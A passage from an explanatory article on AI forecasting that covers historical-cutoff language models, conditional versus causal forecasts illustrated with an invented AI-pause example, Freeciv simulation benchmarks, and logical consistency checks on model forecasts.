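- **Leaks.** Old books contain modern introductions, footnotes and wrong dates. Despite filtering, an earlier version of Talkie knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one knows about the United Nations.
- **Poor scans.** Software has to transcribe the old pages. With ordinary transcriptions, a model learned only 30% as efficiently as with human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.
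- **Modern teachers.** A model needs further training before it can answer questions, and Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers. This can bring back the modern influence they had tried to remove.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, take more care with the last step. They trained their model to answer using only words from old documents, plus a short list of common words such as "the". But the model learned from only 54 billion tokens of text. It scored 43% on an easy science test, compared with 56% for Talkie and 77% for a smaller modern model.

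Models with more recent cutoffs would have more text to train on. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024, so the one with the earliest cutoff could be tested on questions covering more than a decade. Each model has just 1.3 billion parameters, far too few to represent the systems that now compete with superforecasters.

Levine and colleagues think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be much weaker than today's forecasters. The most useful result might be how accuracy falls as models of several sizes forecast further ahead, since researchers could check whether larger models lose accuracy more slowly. They would still have only one history to test against, and the Second World War alone would determine the answers to a large share of the questions.

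### Conditional and causal questions

A planner usually wants to know what a decision would change. This requires a causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), which is the chance of an outcome Y if someone makes X happen. A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), is the chance of Y in the cases where X turns out to be true. The two differ when something else affects both X and Y.

In an example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage. Claude's answer was 62% if the US legislated a pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. A policymaker might conclude that a pause makes disaster about eight times as likely.

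Opus 5's reasoning had been different. It gave such a pause only a 1.5% chance and predicted that Congress would pass one only after a shock, which would probably involve serious damage. The following invented numbers, for 10,000 possible histories, reproduce its forecasts. In them, a pause reduces the risk from 95% to 90% after a shock, when most of the damage has already happened, and from 7% to 5% without a shock.

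| | Histories | Histories with a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 100 | 90 |
| Shock, no pause | 100 | 95 |
| No shock, pause | 49 | 2 |
| No shock, no pause | 9,751 | 683 |

Disaster occurs in 92 of the 149 histories with a pause and in 778 of the 9,851 without one, so the conditional forecasts are 62% and 8%. The causal forecast is 6.7% if Congress passes the pause in all 10,000 histories, because disaster would then occur in 180 of the 200 histories with a shock (90%) and 490 of the other 9,800 (5%). It is 8.8% if Congress passes the pause in none of them. The pause makes disaster less likely, although the conditional forecasts seem to show the opposite.

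The 62% is still useful to someone watching for warning signs, because it implies that news of a pause would probably mean something had gone badly wrong. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed "conditional trees", a way of finding nearer events that would change forecasts of distant AI risks. An event only needs to be correlated with a risk to be useful in this way.

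To get causal answers, forecasters can split conditional questions by the common cause, as in the table, and weight the cases by how likely each is overall. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI makes this practical with many variables. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. The method still fails if the variables leave out an important common cause.

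FutureSearch has a simpler method, which is to tell its system to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The company says this works when one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation choosing whether to fund a grant often meets these conditions, but Congress doesn't. FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed its own example about the pause. It judges the method by reading the system's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a score.

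Before an AI can give good causal forecasts, it has to handle conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. In November 2026, the institute's experts thought AI was still worse at this than the best superforecasters, though they expect gradual improvement. They are preparing a benchmark for conditional forecasting.

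### Replaying history in Freeciv

Scoring a causal forecast requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which researchers can observe in a simulation but never in the real world. The institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, research technologies and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and let it continue.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version. Forecasters get a written report on a game after 60 turns and answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. Simple computer-controlled players then continue the game, and the results are available immediately.

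Nine models forecast distant events less accurately than near ones, with an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the models did at 150 and 210 turns. They also underestimated the risk of collapse. When asked for a level that the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, they gave figures that turned out too high about half the time at the longest horizons. They answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading the reports can't explain the errors.

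The Freeciv test is among the few direct measurements of how AI forecasts become less accurate as events get more distant, though the game's world may not resemble ours. Models that did well in Freeciv tended to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the correlation was only moderate (0.43). The models tested were also older than the ones now leading the rankings.

For causal questions, Lee and colleagues made two changes to saved games: they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models showed a small average gain on both tests. When the researchers phrased a question as a conditional without changing the game, Claude Opus 4.5's score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When they actually switched the government to a republic, the score was 0.360. The model evidently reacted to the change and not just to the phrasing, though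 not necessarily correctly. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and they haven't yet released the matching set of ordinary conditional questions they would need to measure how much harder causal forecasting is.

They could also replay the same game many times. If an event happens in 37 of 100 replays, a forecast of 40% is very good, but scoring it against a single replay would treat the right answer as 0% or 100%. Tetlock and colleagues had asked for simulations because one run of history can't show whether the yearly risk of nuclear war was 5% or a tiny fraction of that.

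### What AI forecasters say about AI

Forecasters can do worse on AI questions than their average scores suggest, as superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. An AI forecaster that copies their methods could have the same weakness, so its scores on AI questions alone are worth checking before using it to predict AI timelines.

Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, that year. The blog counts the forecast as another case of underestimating AI, but it doesn't give the question's wording. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Whether that settles the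 question depends on the resolution criteria. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires publication and then a two-year wait, so a question about winning the prize couldn't resolve as yes in 2026. If a credible proof is enough and this one holds up, the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.90, but one miss wouldn't show that the forecasters are badly calibrated.

Astral Codex Ten also asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blog's author, whose allies are spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, decided that these systems probably aren't good at this kind of question. He has some grounds for this, since AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on AI before. But he admits that it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first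 time they challenge his views. Users can reduce the temptation to reject unwelcome forecasts by deciding, before they see a system's answers, which topics they trust it on.

The institute's experts say that telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix forecasts that are too slow, because the model raises its estimates for all AI-related questions without working out what fast progress would imply. One plausible reason is that the instruction contains no new evidence and mainly indicates which way the user wants the answers to move. A person who expected fast progress would change different forecasts by different amounts. They might greatly raise the chance that AI runs its own research by 2028, barely change their forecasts of next month's benchmark results, and lower the chance that AI companies employ more programmers in 2030 than today.

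The model is weaker at conditional questions, such as whether a policy would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030, even though they seem more precise. Whatever makes its timelines too slow may also distort its picture of a world where superintelligence arrives by then.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Even before outcomes are known, a user can check whether a system's forecasts contradict one another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts against three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The probabilities of a full set of alternatives, such as all the candidates in an election, must also add up to 100%. And a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so AGI by 2030 can't be more likely than AGI by 2035.

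Current systems often give probabilities that should add up to 100% but don't. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, with web search, about each event separately. For pairs of opposite events, the squared error was 0.047, which implies that the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. For full sets of alternatives, the total was typically off by about 47 points.

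Conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency with a model's overall forecast. Opus 5's figures for the pause imply an overall chance of disaster of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8%, or about 8.8%. If the model gave 20% when asked directly, at least one of its four numbers would have to be wrong, although the check can't reveal which. Comparing a model's new AI dates with its forecasts for jobs or electricity use could similarly reveal that it has adopted a fast-progress view only superficially.

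Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make every forecast better. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and its opposite 30%, and the true chances are 90% and 10%. The smallest correction that makes the model's forecasts add up to 100% changes them to 80% and 20%. The total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.02, but the forecast that was exactly right is off by 10 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise those forecasts together. The table compares this method with others on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026.

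| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions about alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest correction that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were much less accurate than the trained model, and one made the forecasts worse than before. Averaging ten runs achieved about 70% of the trained model's improvement, so much of the benefit may come from making more forecasts. The reasoning also helped, since the trained model's gain fell to 2.7% without it.

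Checking forecasts for contradictions can reveal errors, but forecasts that pass can still be wrong. One model might give AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 30% by 2050, while another gives 50%, 80% and 90%. Both sets of forecasts are consistent. A model that bases every AI forecast on the slower progress of earlier decades could also be consistent and still predict every milestone too late.
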